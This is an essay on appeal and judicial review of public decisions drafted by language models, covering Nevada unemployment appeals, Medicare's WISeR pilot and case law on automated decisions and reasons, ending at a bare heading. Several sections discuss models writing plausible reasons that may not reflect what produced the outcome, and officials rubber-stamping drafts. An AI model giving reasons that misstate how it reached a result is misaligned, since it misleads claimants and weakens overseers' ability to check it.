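# Appeal and review of decisions first made by language models

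## What appeals, reasons and hearings are for

Public bodies decide every year whether millions of people will get unemployment pay, disability support, a visa or a place to live. The first decision on a claim, before any review or appeal, is called the first-instance decision. Because officials get some of these decisions wrong, most legal systems have procedures in which the agency gives reasons, the person can answer the case against them, and someone else can look at the matter again. These procedures developed in administrative law, the law on how public bodies use their powers, for decisions that an official made after reading a file. Some public bodies now give part of that work to a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which can read a case file and write a decision with reasons.

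The older process also makes many mistakes. In the United States, the states run unemployment insurance under federal oversight, and each year the federal Labor Department checks random samples of refused claims by reviewing the files and interviewing people again. Using those checks, O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for a workers' rights group, puts the share of improper refusals over the past ten years at between 9 and 19 percent, meaning refusals where the law and the facts entitled the worker to the money. Any machine that takes over the first decision should be judged against that error rate.

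### One refused claim, stage by stage

A Nevada case on Our Nevada Judges, a website about the state's courts, shows the usual route to an appeal. A worker named Barbieri left a job and signed a form that gave resignation as the reason. The state's Employment Security Division refused unemployment benefits. When the agency refuses a claim, Nevada law requires it to send a written notice with its reasons and the length of the disqualification. The worker needs the reasons to know how to respond, because an alleged resignation calls for a different response from an allegation of misconduct. The refusal becomes final after 11 days unless the worker asks for reconsideration or appeals.

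Internal reconsideration is the cheapest form of review. *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, a study of British practice, defines it as reconsideration by a different official within the same public body. British benefit claimants must go through it before they can reach a tribunal, and in immigration it has replaced long-established appeal rights altogether. American states vary in how they use it. A flowchart in *How the Appeal Process Works* (2009), from Michigan's unemployment agency (UIA), puts a "redetermination" between the first decision and the judge's hearing, with a note that the agency may skip it. In Nevada the agency can reopen its own decision for a year because of error, mistake or additional information, but not once a tribunal has ruled.

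The tribunal carries out merits review, in which a new decider decides the case afresh and may substitute a different outcome. Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner's *Reviewing the merits of a case* describes the reviewer as "standing in the shoes" of the original decider, often with fresh evidence to consider. U.S. federal law requires every state to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim it denies, according to the Department of Labor's *Appeals*. Nevada's tribunal is a single salaried examiner, who must develop all the facts, can hear evidence that a court would exclude, and may take up issues that the agency never raised. Barbieri's examiner upheld the refusal on the ground that the employer had fired Barbieri for misconduct, which differed from the account on the form.

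Most states add a second level of appeal. In Nevada, a party has a right to appeal to the Board of Review only if the examiner changed the agency's decision. If a worker has lost twice, the Board decides whether to hear the case. The Board can take new evidence or rely on the existing evidence, and a Nevada court, in an opinion on FindLaw, calls it "an independent trier of fact". The Board also ruled against Barbieri.

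The remaining step was judicial review, in which a court checks that a decision was lawful and fairly made, usually without deciding the case itself. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets out the usual questions, which are whether the decider followed a fair procedure, stayed within their legal powers and reached a result within the range of reasonable ones. In Nevada, if evidence supports the Board's findings of fact and there was no fraud, the court must accept them and decide only questions of law. The court works from the record, which is the material the agency and the tribunals based their decisions on, including a transcript of the testimony. The district court granted review in Barbieri's case because, although swearing at work might have amounted to misconduct, the examiner had made no findings of fact on the point.

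### Which stage does what

Agencies often run appeals without having decided what they are for. *Agency Appellate Systems*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, urges agencies to identify and publish the purposes of their appeals, because those purposes should determine which cases an appeal body hears and its standard of review (how wrong a decision must be before the body will overturn it). The purposes it lists include correcting errors, keeping decisions consistent, ensuring political accountability and keeping the agency aware of problems in its own system.

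The obvious purpose is to correct errors, which is mostly the job of reconsideration and the tribunal. O'Rourke traces improper refusals to agencies that misapply the law, but also to employers who send in wrong or incomplete reports and workers who misunderstand the questions. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors that federal reviewers found in refusals for insufficient earnings. An examiner who will look at a pay slip can correct a missing wage entry, but a court that has to accept the agency's facts can do little about it. O'Rourke points out that even the examiner's correction comes late, because the rent falls due while the appeal is pending.

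Courts specialize in keeping officials within the law. Tribunals apply the law too, but they usually belong to the same system as the agency, and a court can rule that the whole system has misread its statute or left out a step. A court may therefore quash a refusal that was quite possibly correct. Barbieri's swearing may well have been misconduct, but someone still had to find the facts that would make it misconduct.

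A single appeal cannot ensure that similar cases are decided alike. That depends on boards and courts whose rulings bind or guide the deciders below, and on agencies that read those rulings. The Australian Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) gives merits review two aims: the correct and preferable decision for the person concerned and, over the longer term, better and more consistent first decisions. The second aim can be met only if the people who make first decisions learn of reversals. Consistency is also not an absolute good in law. Sales cites the old rule that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

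Another purpose is respect for the person. Sales reports research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to how fair they judge the procedure, and finds that hearings, besides producing information, give people the experience of being listened to by a fellow human being. Nearly all of this respect comes from the written reasons and the tribunal hearing, since British judicial review ordinarily takes no oral evidence and a Nevada judge reads a transcript. Respect is also the purpose that accuracy figures cannot measure, because an agency could refuse only people who deserved refusal and still treat them badly by never telling them why or letting them answer.

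### How a language model decides a case

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds it text with words missing and adjusts the parameters until the model gives those words a high probability. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

To decide a claim, an agency sends the model one long text. The text starts with instructions, which include the statute, the agency's policies and the required format for the decision. The file follows, with the employer's report, the worker's statement and the wage records. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Hundreds or thousands of rounds produce a letter that grants or refuses the claim and explains why. Many current models write pages of working before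 the letter, and some can look things up as they go, but the same procedure produces both the working and the letter.

The software usually draws the next fragment of text at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same file can produce a refusal on one run and a grant on the next. This hardly matters in a clear case, where nearly all the probability is on one outcome, but it can decide a close claim, such as one that depends on whether a particular outburst was misconduct. An agency can reduce the randomness, though small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic may still change a result.

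Vendors also release new models every few months and retire old ones, and a new version may weigh the same file differently. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations to the US government, that nobody can properly contest an automated decision unless the same inputs still give the same outputs at the time of the challenge. They recommend version control and thorough records. This standard is demanding for a language model, because the agency would have to keep the exact version, instructions and settings for as long as anyone can reopen the case. In Nevada, that is one year for an ordinary mistake and two years if someone hid or misstated a material fact. An agency that rents its model from a vendor may not be able to promise that it can keep the same version that long.

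The model generates the reasons in the letter the same way it generates the rest of the text. It writes a paragraph about misconduct because such a paragraph is probable, given the file and the words so far. The reasons are faithful if they describe what actually produced the refusal, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they do, and a reader can't tell from the letter whether they do. Human officials can also justify a decision with reasons that didn't produce it.

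One model may decide every claim in a state. When a hundred officials decide claims, their habits differ, so their mistakes partly differ too. A model that misreads a clause is likely to make a shared error, a mistake repeated across many cases because the same system decided them all. Australia's robodebt scheme did this with a simple income-averaging formula. Sales counts consistency among the benefits of automation, since no official in a field like immigration or welfare could check a decision against all the earlier ones. A language model is consistent in an unusual way, because it has the same leanings in every case but its decisions in close cases depend partly on chance.

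### Rule programs and risk scores

Most of the law and scholarship on automated government developed around systems other than language models. The scholarship effectively starts with Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article about American agencies whose computers had gone from helping officials make decisions to making them in the officials' place. Many of these computers ran fixed-rule programs. Programmers translated the eligibility rules into tables, and the software applied the tables to the facts a caseworker entered.

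Errors arose when programmers translated rules into code. Citron gives the example of a rule that limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that lead to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. In Colorado, a benefits system launched in September 2004 issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated rules. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. Citron argued that a mistranslated rule is legally a new rule, so the agency had in effect made policy without the required public consultation and had hidden it inside what looked like individual decisions.

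An investigator can trace an error in a rule program. The same facts always give the same answer, and an expert can find the wrong line by checking the program's tables against the statute. Colorado's claimants could not do this themselves because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, but an expert could still have found the error in the tables.

To produce a statistical risk score, analysts choose some variables and fit weights to past cases. The result is a number, such as the likelihood that a claim is fraudulent. The score has no effect on a case until an official acts on it or the agency sets a cutoff. With traditional statistics, as Sales notes, one can show how much each variable contributed, but systems that find their own patterns in the data give no such breakdown. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) called for regulators to be able to test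 scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and for individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them.

A language model looks more like the official than like either of these. It can take in a worker's own account of a quarrel, apply a loose standard such as misconduct and follow an exception to an exception, so some of the older objections lose force. Sales worries that automated systems "apply rigid criteria to factual scenarios" and so miss what is particular about a person, a criticism that fits Colorado's tables much better than a language model. Other objections become stronger, because a language model has no table to open or short list of weights to read. The nearest equivalent is the agency's written instructions, but they give a weaker assurance than code does because the model will only probably follow them.

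### What the safeguards took for granted

Citron thought that automation undermined several assumptions of twentieth-century administrative law. The plainest is that a person made the first decision, and many safeguards rely on this without mentioning it. As Citron observes, the law assesses a hearing officer's impartiality by looking for connections with the parties. A model has none, so it passes the test whatever its leanings. In a ruling that Sales still treats as a leading one on reasons, Britain's highest court held that a minister who fixes a prisoner's term must show "how his mind is working". Internal reconsideration is worth having because a second official may see the file differently, but a second reading by the same model may amount to another draw from the same probabilities. An official whose decisions are repeatedly reversed may learn something, whereas a model goes on as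 before until somebody rewrites its instructions, retrains it or replaces it. Which safeguards, then, needed a human first decider to work, and what can do that human's part when a model decides first?

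## Where language models already decide, and when their output can be appealed

How much of the work a human still does depends on what the agency asks the model to do. The model can summarize the file for an official, who then decides, or it can recommend an outcome. It can draft the whole decision, including the reasons, for an official to approve before it takes effect, which is called human sign-off. It can also decide alone, in which case the letter is sent before anyone has read it.

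These four degrees of delegation leave the official in different positions. With a summary, the official still has to choose an outcome and defend it, although the summary may have left out the decisive fact. A recommendation gives the official an answer to accept or resist. With a finished draft, agreeing is always less work than disagreeing, because the official can just sign the draft instead of writing a new decision.

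Courts already use language models for summaries and drafts. In Evans v HMRC (2025), the British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarize documents and took full responsibility for the decision. In 2024, the intermediate court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a language model that helps judges with many steps of a case, including drafting judgments. In Nevada's unemployment appeals and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator system, a model also writes drafts that a person signs.

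Clear cases of a language model refusing people on its own are hard to find. Agencies have automated whole decisions for years, but with programs that follow fixed rules. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automatic decisions, but only if another legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or room for judgment. A rule-based program can handle most such cases. Agencies are interested in language models mainly for cases that do need judgment, and the German law still requires a person to decide those.

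### Nevada: a model at the appeal stage

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) chose to use its language model at the appeal stage, after an official has already granted or refused the unemployment claim. A referee hears the appeal and then has 30 days to write a decision. During the pandemic, referees fell far behind in writing decisions. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* reports that weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 and that more than 40,000 appeals piled up, while few referees knew the law well enough to hear them.

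DETR started working with Google in September 2023, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a 2026 article in The Nevada Independent, puts the project's total cost at $2.6 million, of which about $1.1 million had been spent by then. Hearings take place over Zoom. The tool receives the transcript and the documents, compares them with state and federal law and relevant cases, and writes a proposed ruling. The referee checks the findings and legal citations, and the ruling takes effect only once the referee signs it.

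Officials have given two different accounts of how long this takes. In 2025 DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the tool took two minutes to produce a draft and the referee took another three to five to check it, compared with 15 minutes to a day for a referee working alone. In 2026 the agency's figures were five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for the human review, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI. By the later figures, the tool saves much time in a long case with many witnesses but may add time in a simple one.

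The two estimates also imply very different checks. A hearing can last five hours, and nobody can compare a draft with a transcript that long in three minutes. Stanfield answers that the referees were at the hearing and know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over an official who first learns of the case from the model's draft, at least while they remember the hearing well.

The results that officials announced in 2025 probably describe trials, or hopes, more than a working service. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a government technology award, reports that the tool cut response times by up to 75 percent. But in 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the tool was still weeks from going into use because it wasn't accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents.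 DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that the agency had fixed both faults but that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers must judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. The state wants somewhat better than that. If the tool only just met the target, referees would receive a wrong draft in about one appeal in ten, at the stage meant to correct the agency's mistakes. That error rate would fall within O'Rourke's range for improper refusals at the first stage, though the two rates measure different things. If referees sign most of the wrong drafts, the appeal may be little more reliable than the refusal it reviews.

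A worker who loses at this stage may have only judicial review left. Barbieri won there because the examiner's findings left out a standard part of a decision, an omission a language model would rarely make. The next worker in Barbieri's position may therefore face a complete set of findings that the court has to accept, and the text will not show whether the referee or the model made them.

DETR does not ask claimants to consent to any of this. State senator Dina Neal, who sponsored a failed bill on AI oversight, objects that the state is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. Another senator, Skip Daly, expects referees to grow comfortable with the tool as they get used to it. He is describing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on this bias.

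### Medicare: who refuses the treatment

Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring advance approval. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring it for 13 services in six states. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received an injection for back pain every quarter for several years. In February, Curry drove to Oklahoma City, learned there that the injection now needed approval, and had to come back about a month later, driving ten hours in total for one injection.

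Private technology companies review the requests. Under the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from Medicare's agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a human clinician must review every refusal, so software can at most recommend or draft one. Approvals don't require this review, so software may approve a request on its own, and CMS hopes for "auto-approvals" wherever possible. This difference makes sense if the only worry is wrongful refusal, since patients do not appeal approvals.

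However, the clinician who confirms a refusal works for the vendor, which earns a share of the spending its refusals avert. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and submits a claim, a regional Medicare contractor formally denies payment. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that this contractor approves or denies the claim based on the vendor's decision. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes GAO's conclusion that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. In practice, then, a vendor's clinician who has seen the software's output makes the final refusal, and the contractor gives it legal effect.

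Only the contractor's denial of a claim can be appealed. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*, a guide for medical billers, explains that this denial creates the "initial determination" that appeal rights attach to. A doctor whose advance request fails can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. To get an independent review, the doctor has to provide the treatment, bill for it and have the claim denied. Before providing the treatment, the doctor must give the patient written notice that Medicare is not expected to pay. For a patient who cannot risk having to pay the bill, the vendor's refusal is final in practice, although Medicare has not yet legally denied anything.

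CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against vendors refusing too many requests. CMS audits the vendors' decisions, pays only once per patient for a given service, makes the vendor cover the cost of every resubmission, and pays nothing for a refusal that is overturned on appeal. The last protection works only if someone appeals, so it doesn't help patients who gave up at the first stage. The audits could cover those cases, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found from CMS's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

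EFF had to sue to get that guide. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, published about 1,000 pages from the lawsuit in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, added more than 800 in October. By EFF's account of the September records, two vendors alone refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Madley and Wolf (2026), in *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, report for an advocacy group that one contractor in Washington, the state Virtix covers, approved 47 percent of requests through March 30. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that the refusals were wrong, but it does show how much depends on the clinician's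 review.

The delays are easier to judge, because CMS had set a target of 72 hours. One request waited 83 days. In letters that Hanson describes, CMS told the New Jersey vendor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS told the Arizona vendor that it had learned of no letters going out to doctors or patients. It also wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" and about blank or incomplete letters. A doctor can't tell from a blank letter what to change in the next submission. The New Jersey and Arizona vendors blamed a rushed start and said they had solved most of the problems.

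It is still uncertain how many patients lost treatment they needed. In survey responses, Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited, and 16 Washington hospitals reported that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks to get approved. Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not show what happened to individual patients. EFF's September article gives figures for refusals and waiting times but not for appeals, so nobody can yet calculate how often an independent reviewer agrees with the vendors.

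It is also not publicly known whether any of the vendors uses a language model. CMS invited them to use artificial intelligence and machine learning, terms that cover both simple risk scores and systems that read medical notes. EFF writes that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data trained them. Software from Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, did not evaluate requests at first. The company had warned CMS a month before the launch that its product was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the product was ready. WISeR is therefore weak evidence about language models in particular, but it is relevant here because a machine's output passes through a clinician and a contractor before anyone can appeal it.

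### An arbitrator by agreement

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes which parties agree to keep out of court, introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The arbitrator started with construction disputes argued on documents alone, and both sides have to opt in. The association developed the system with a unit of the consulting firm McKinsey, using the reasoning in more than 1,500 of the association's past construction cases.

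The system first sorts the submissions into claims and evidence, and the parties check that it has their arguments right. It then drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and signs. If the system has missed a document, the party who submitted it is the most likely to notice, and the check lets that party object before the system drafts an award. Nevada's process, as officials describe it, has no similar check.

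The human arbitrator's signature matters even more here than the Nevada referee's. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside only for a few serious defects, such as fraud, evident partiality or arbitrators exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake of fact or law is not enough, so one that the arbitrator misses will stand unless the parties have arranged a private appeal. Businesses may reasonably accept that risk to save time and money on a small dispute. But a person who needs unemployment pay has no other agency to apply to, so an arrangement that is fair in arbitration because the parties agreed to it is not necessarily fair in a benefits office that uses similar software.

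### When an output is legally a decision

People can usually appeal only a decision. A summary or recommendation has no legal effect of its own, so the person affected normally waits for the official's decision and then argues that bad advice made it flawed. A draft that an official signs is the official's decision, whoever wrote it. Cases where no human has made up their mind about the outcome are harder, and courts have approached them in several ways.

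In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered a dispute over a template letter. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a computer system, which produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it on time. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had agreed to waive it.

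Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had not reached any conclusion on the interest and had not checked the letter before it went out. The letter was therefore not a decision, and Pintarich could not hold the tax office to it.

Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that agencies increasingly produce outcomes with no human mental process at any point, and that the legal idea of a decision has to reflect how they work. The letter came from an official with authority to decide, and anyone who received it would have taken it for a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law to let an agency disown such a letter because of what an official had or had not thought.

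The majority's rule has some merit. It stops a software fault from giving away public money that no official meant to give, and the majority regarded the facts as unusual. It can also help a claimant, who could argue that an automatic refusal was no decision, so the claim is still pending and a court should order the agency to decide it. But this is a slow way to get a benefit, and a tribunal that reviews decisions would meanwhile have nothing to review. As an agency automated more of its work, it would make fewer decisions in the legal sense. Kerr's approach avoids that result and is better for a system that produces thousands of refusals.

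The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, so the majority's test applies unless a statute displaces it. Australia's Migration Act displaces it for some decisions by treating a computer program's decision under an approved arrangement as the minister's own. Such a clause gives the person affected a decision to appeal and establishes who is legally responsible for it, but it doesn't establish whether anyone considered the case.

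Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorizes or that the person explicitly consents to, and these come with safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, the safeguards must at least allow the person to get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

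In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and that person wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to.

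Under this reasoning, a system's recommendation can be the decision if officials nearly always follow it, even though a person announces the outcome. The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance has to be, so an agency whose officials depart from the model in, say, one case in eight could argue either way. The GDPR does not govern American Medicare claims, but the SCHUFA reasoning fits the division between vendor and contractor well. The vendor's refusal would be the decision, since the contractor follows it. Whether that decision was solely automated would depend on what the vendor's clinician actually did.

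Canadian courts have paid more attention to the finished decision than to how the decider produced it. In Haghshenas v Canada (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that software called Chinook had in effect refused the application. Chinook helps immigration officers process applications in bulk and is much simpler than a language model. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. The court considered whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, regardless of whether artificial intelligence had played a part.

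An older Canadian case suggests how hard it would be to prove that a decision-maker had not exercised their own judgment. In Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his decision almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada called this poor practice but held that copying alone was not a reason to overturn the decision. Courts presume that judges do their job, so a challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues independently. The judge in Cojocaru had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which helped to show that he had thought about the case independently.

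A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, put questions to ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical fees and quoted the answers in the ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had decided the case and worked out the reasons before consulting the program. Under that reasoning, a process that begins with the model's draft is much harder to defend.

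### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose an official approves 200 model drafts a day and changes none of them. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each case. If a proper check takes 10 to 30 minutes, as Nevada's agency estimated in 2026, the official could complete 16 to 48 cases a day.

An official who reviews 200 drafts a day and changes nothing for months is almost certainly missing mistakes, unless the model is far more accurate than any agency has asked for. If the model were right in 90 percent of cases, the Nevada target, and its errors were independent, a day's drafts would contain about 20 mistakes, and the chance of a day with none would be less than one in a billion. At 99 percent accuracy, about 13 percent of days would have no mistakes, but only about one five-day week in 23,000 would have none. Real figures would differ because errors with a shared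 cause come in clusters.

Under the Pintarich test, each approval would probably count as a decision. Unlike the official at the Australian tax office, this official intends to issue the letter and accept its result, and a court would struggle to say how many seconds of thought count as a mental process. The claimant can still appeal but cannot complain separately about the official's inattention.

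European law gives the claimant more grounds for a challenge. The EU's data protection authorities, in their guidelines on automated decisions, warn that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatic results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found in 2023 that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". A review by an official with 2.4 minutes and no record of changing results would have trouble meeting any of these standards.

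In Canada, a refusal would stand if its reasons were reasonable on the record, and a model can write reasonable-looking reasons for nearly any outcome. Evidence could rebut the presumption in the official's favor, and a log showing that the official approved 200 drafts a day without changing any might persuade a reasonable person. But an individual claimant sees only one file and one letter, and a single appeal does not ordinarily bring out the agency's data on all its cases, which is where the proof lies. American claimants face a further obstacle. Since United States v. Morgan (1941), courts have generally refused to let litigants question officials about how they reached a decision.

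A refusal should therefore be open to appeal because of its effect on the person, whether or not anyone considered it first. If no one exercised real judgment, that should be a further ground for challenging the refusal, never a reason to say there was no decision. Under that rule, Pintarich could have relied on the letter, and a Medicare patient could appeal a vendor's refusal before having to choose between going without treatment and risking the bill.

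## The duty to give reasons when a model writes them

A person who wants to appeal starts from the written reasons. Officials used to write those reasons themselves or pick them from a list of stock paragraphs. A language model can produce a full page in seconds that cites the right statute and incorporates the claimant's account. Whether that page is useful depends on what the reasons are for.

### Understanding, contesting and thinking twice

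The simplest purpose of giving reasons is to help the person understand the result, and generated text does this well. Some doctors received blank letters under Medicare's pilot, whereas a model could write a plain explanation, in the patient's own language, of which condition the request had failed to meet. However, that explanation can be false and still be just as easy to understand.

Reasons should also let the person contest the decision or fix the problem, and even a true reason may not be enough for that. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) turned the rules of seven systems, including food stamps, public housing and federal student aid, into programs that decided invented requests. Twenty language models then explained the refusals. One family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone ruled it out. A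 model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

In six of the seven systems, when a refusal rested on several independent grounds, fixing only one almost never changed the result. The strongest models cited enough grounds for a new application to succeed in 92 to 99 percent of these refusals, and the smallest in only 23 to 70 percent. When four or more grounds applied, even the strongest models averaged 84 percent. Adding a one-sentence instruction to name every ground helped all the weaker models. Arunkumar V also had other models check the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the checkers approved 84 to 89 percent and could hardly distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether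 acting on the explanation would work, the best checker could distinguish them almost perfectly. An official who reads drafts only for accuracy would probably also fail to notice when an explanation is useless.

Finally, having to give reasons disciplines the decider. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, describe a judge who starts with a snap judgment and a vague idea of the statute. To write the opinion, the judge has to go back to the sources, and may find that they don't support the first view. A tool that instantly drafts a good defense of that view removes this occasion for doubt. An official who signs a model's draft also misses it, because reading someone else's argument tests one's own view less than constructing the argument would.

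### Pasquale and Malgieri's argument

The two law professors conclude that agencies should not use generated reasons to justify decisions at all. They consider a hypothetical system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. Such a system could save people a long wait. Of about a million Americans who applied for disability insurance in one year, 36 percent succeeded at first and 59 percent in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money that was already due to them. But nobody could explain a complex score in words, and an agency might ask a language model to write the missing explanation. The argument against doing so has four steps:

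1. Due process entitles people to the actual grounds of an official decision, in terms that a human can follow.
2. A complex scoring system produces a result without stating any such grounds, so they have to come from somewhere else.
3. A language model can predict what a justification for the result would look like, but it cannot reliably identify what produced the result.
4. The generated text is therefore an imitation of reasoning, fitted to the outcome afterwards, and an agency that sends it out has not given its reasons.

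Pasquale and Malgieri would never let automation refuse a claim that has passed "a low threshold of plausibility". They would let a scoring system grant the most urgent claims without written reasons, as a humanitarian exception outside the ordinary legal process.

The third step is supported partly by the claim that predicting the next word is not reasoning. That claim was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than for current ones, but the argument does not depend on it, because even an excellent lawyer could not report the grounds of a scoring system they had no access to. The third step is less certain when the same model reaches the outcome and writes the reasons, as Nevada's appeals tool does. Experiments are then needed to test whether the stated reasons match how the model reached the outcome.

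In 2019, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a much easier test, under which courts may legitimately use a program's opinions if readers cannot tell them from those of expert human judges. Pasquale and Malgieri object that law changes, so judges would have to keep testing the program, which might take as much time as it saves. A more basic problem is that the test measures only how good the writing is, so an opinion could pass easily even if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with what produced the outcome.

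### Holding an agency to its stated reasons

One reply is that the first step holds machines to a standard that people can't meet. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. Judges and officials are presumably no better at observing their own minds. The law also doesn't always require decision-makers to write their own reasons. A Canadian judge copied most of his from one side's submissions, and the copying did not invalidate his decision.

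This reply weakens the first step but does not remove it, because one model's hidden influence can become a shared error. A model also has the advantage that an agency can make it decide the same case again with one page missing from the file, as often as the agency likes, which is impossible with an official.

A second reply is that the law can hold an authority to its stated reasons, whatever caused them. The main American example is the Chenery rule, under which a court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had restricted what a company's managers could do with shares they had bought during its reorganization, relying on court precedents about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those precedents did not support the order, refused to consider other grounds for it, and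 sent the case back to the Commission.

Under the rule, a federal agency that loses confidence in a refusal letter cannot have a model write a better one for the court. British courts take a similar approach. In R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov (1996), the council had refused housing because it did not believe a family's account of harassment, but later told the court that it would have refused even if the account were true. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason.

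Chenery gives less protection against reasons that never reflected how the decision was made. A model writes its reasons at the same time as its decision, so they always meet the rule's requirement that reasons be given at the time. The rule also lets an agency reach the same result again for new reasons. The Commission did this in Chenery's case, drawing on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. Writing new reasons used to take enough work that an agency had to consider whether the result was worth defending, but a model can write them in minutes.

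American courts occasionally reject a reason because it was not the real one. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. Evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had already wanted the question and had gone looking for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. The evidence included emails and testimony from outside the ordinary record, which someone challenging one refused benefit claim will rarely obtain.

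Holding agencies to their stated reasons therefore works best when the rule is clear. If the letter says the earnings were too low and they were in fact high enough, the refusal fails, whatever actually caused it. This approach works badly under loose standards such as misconduct or good cause, where agencies most want to use language models, because a skilled writer can defend either result.

### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

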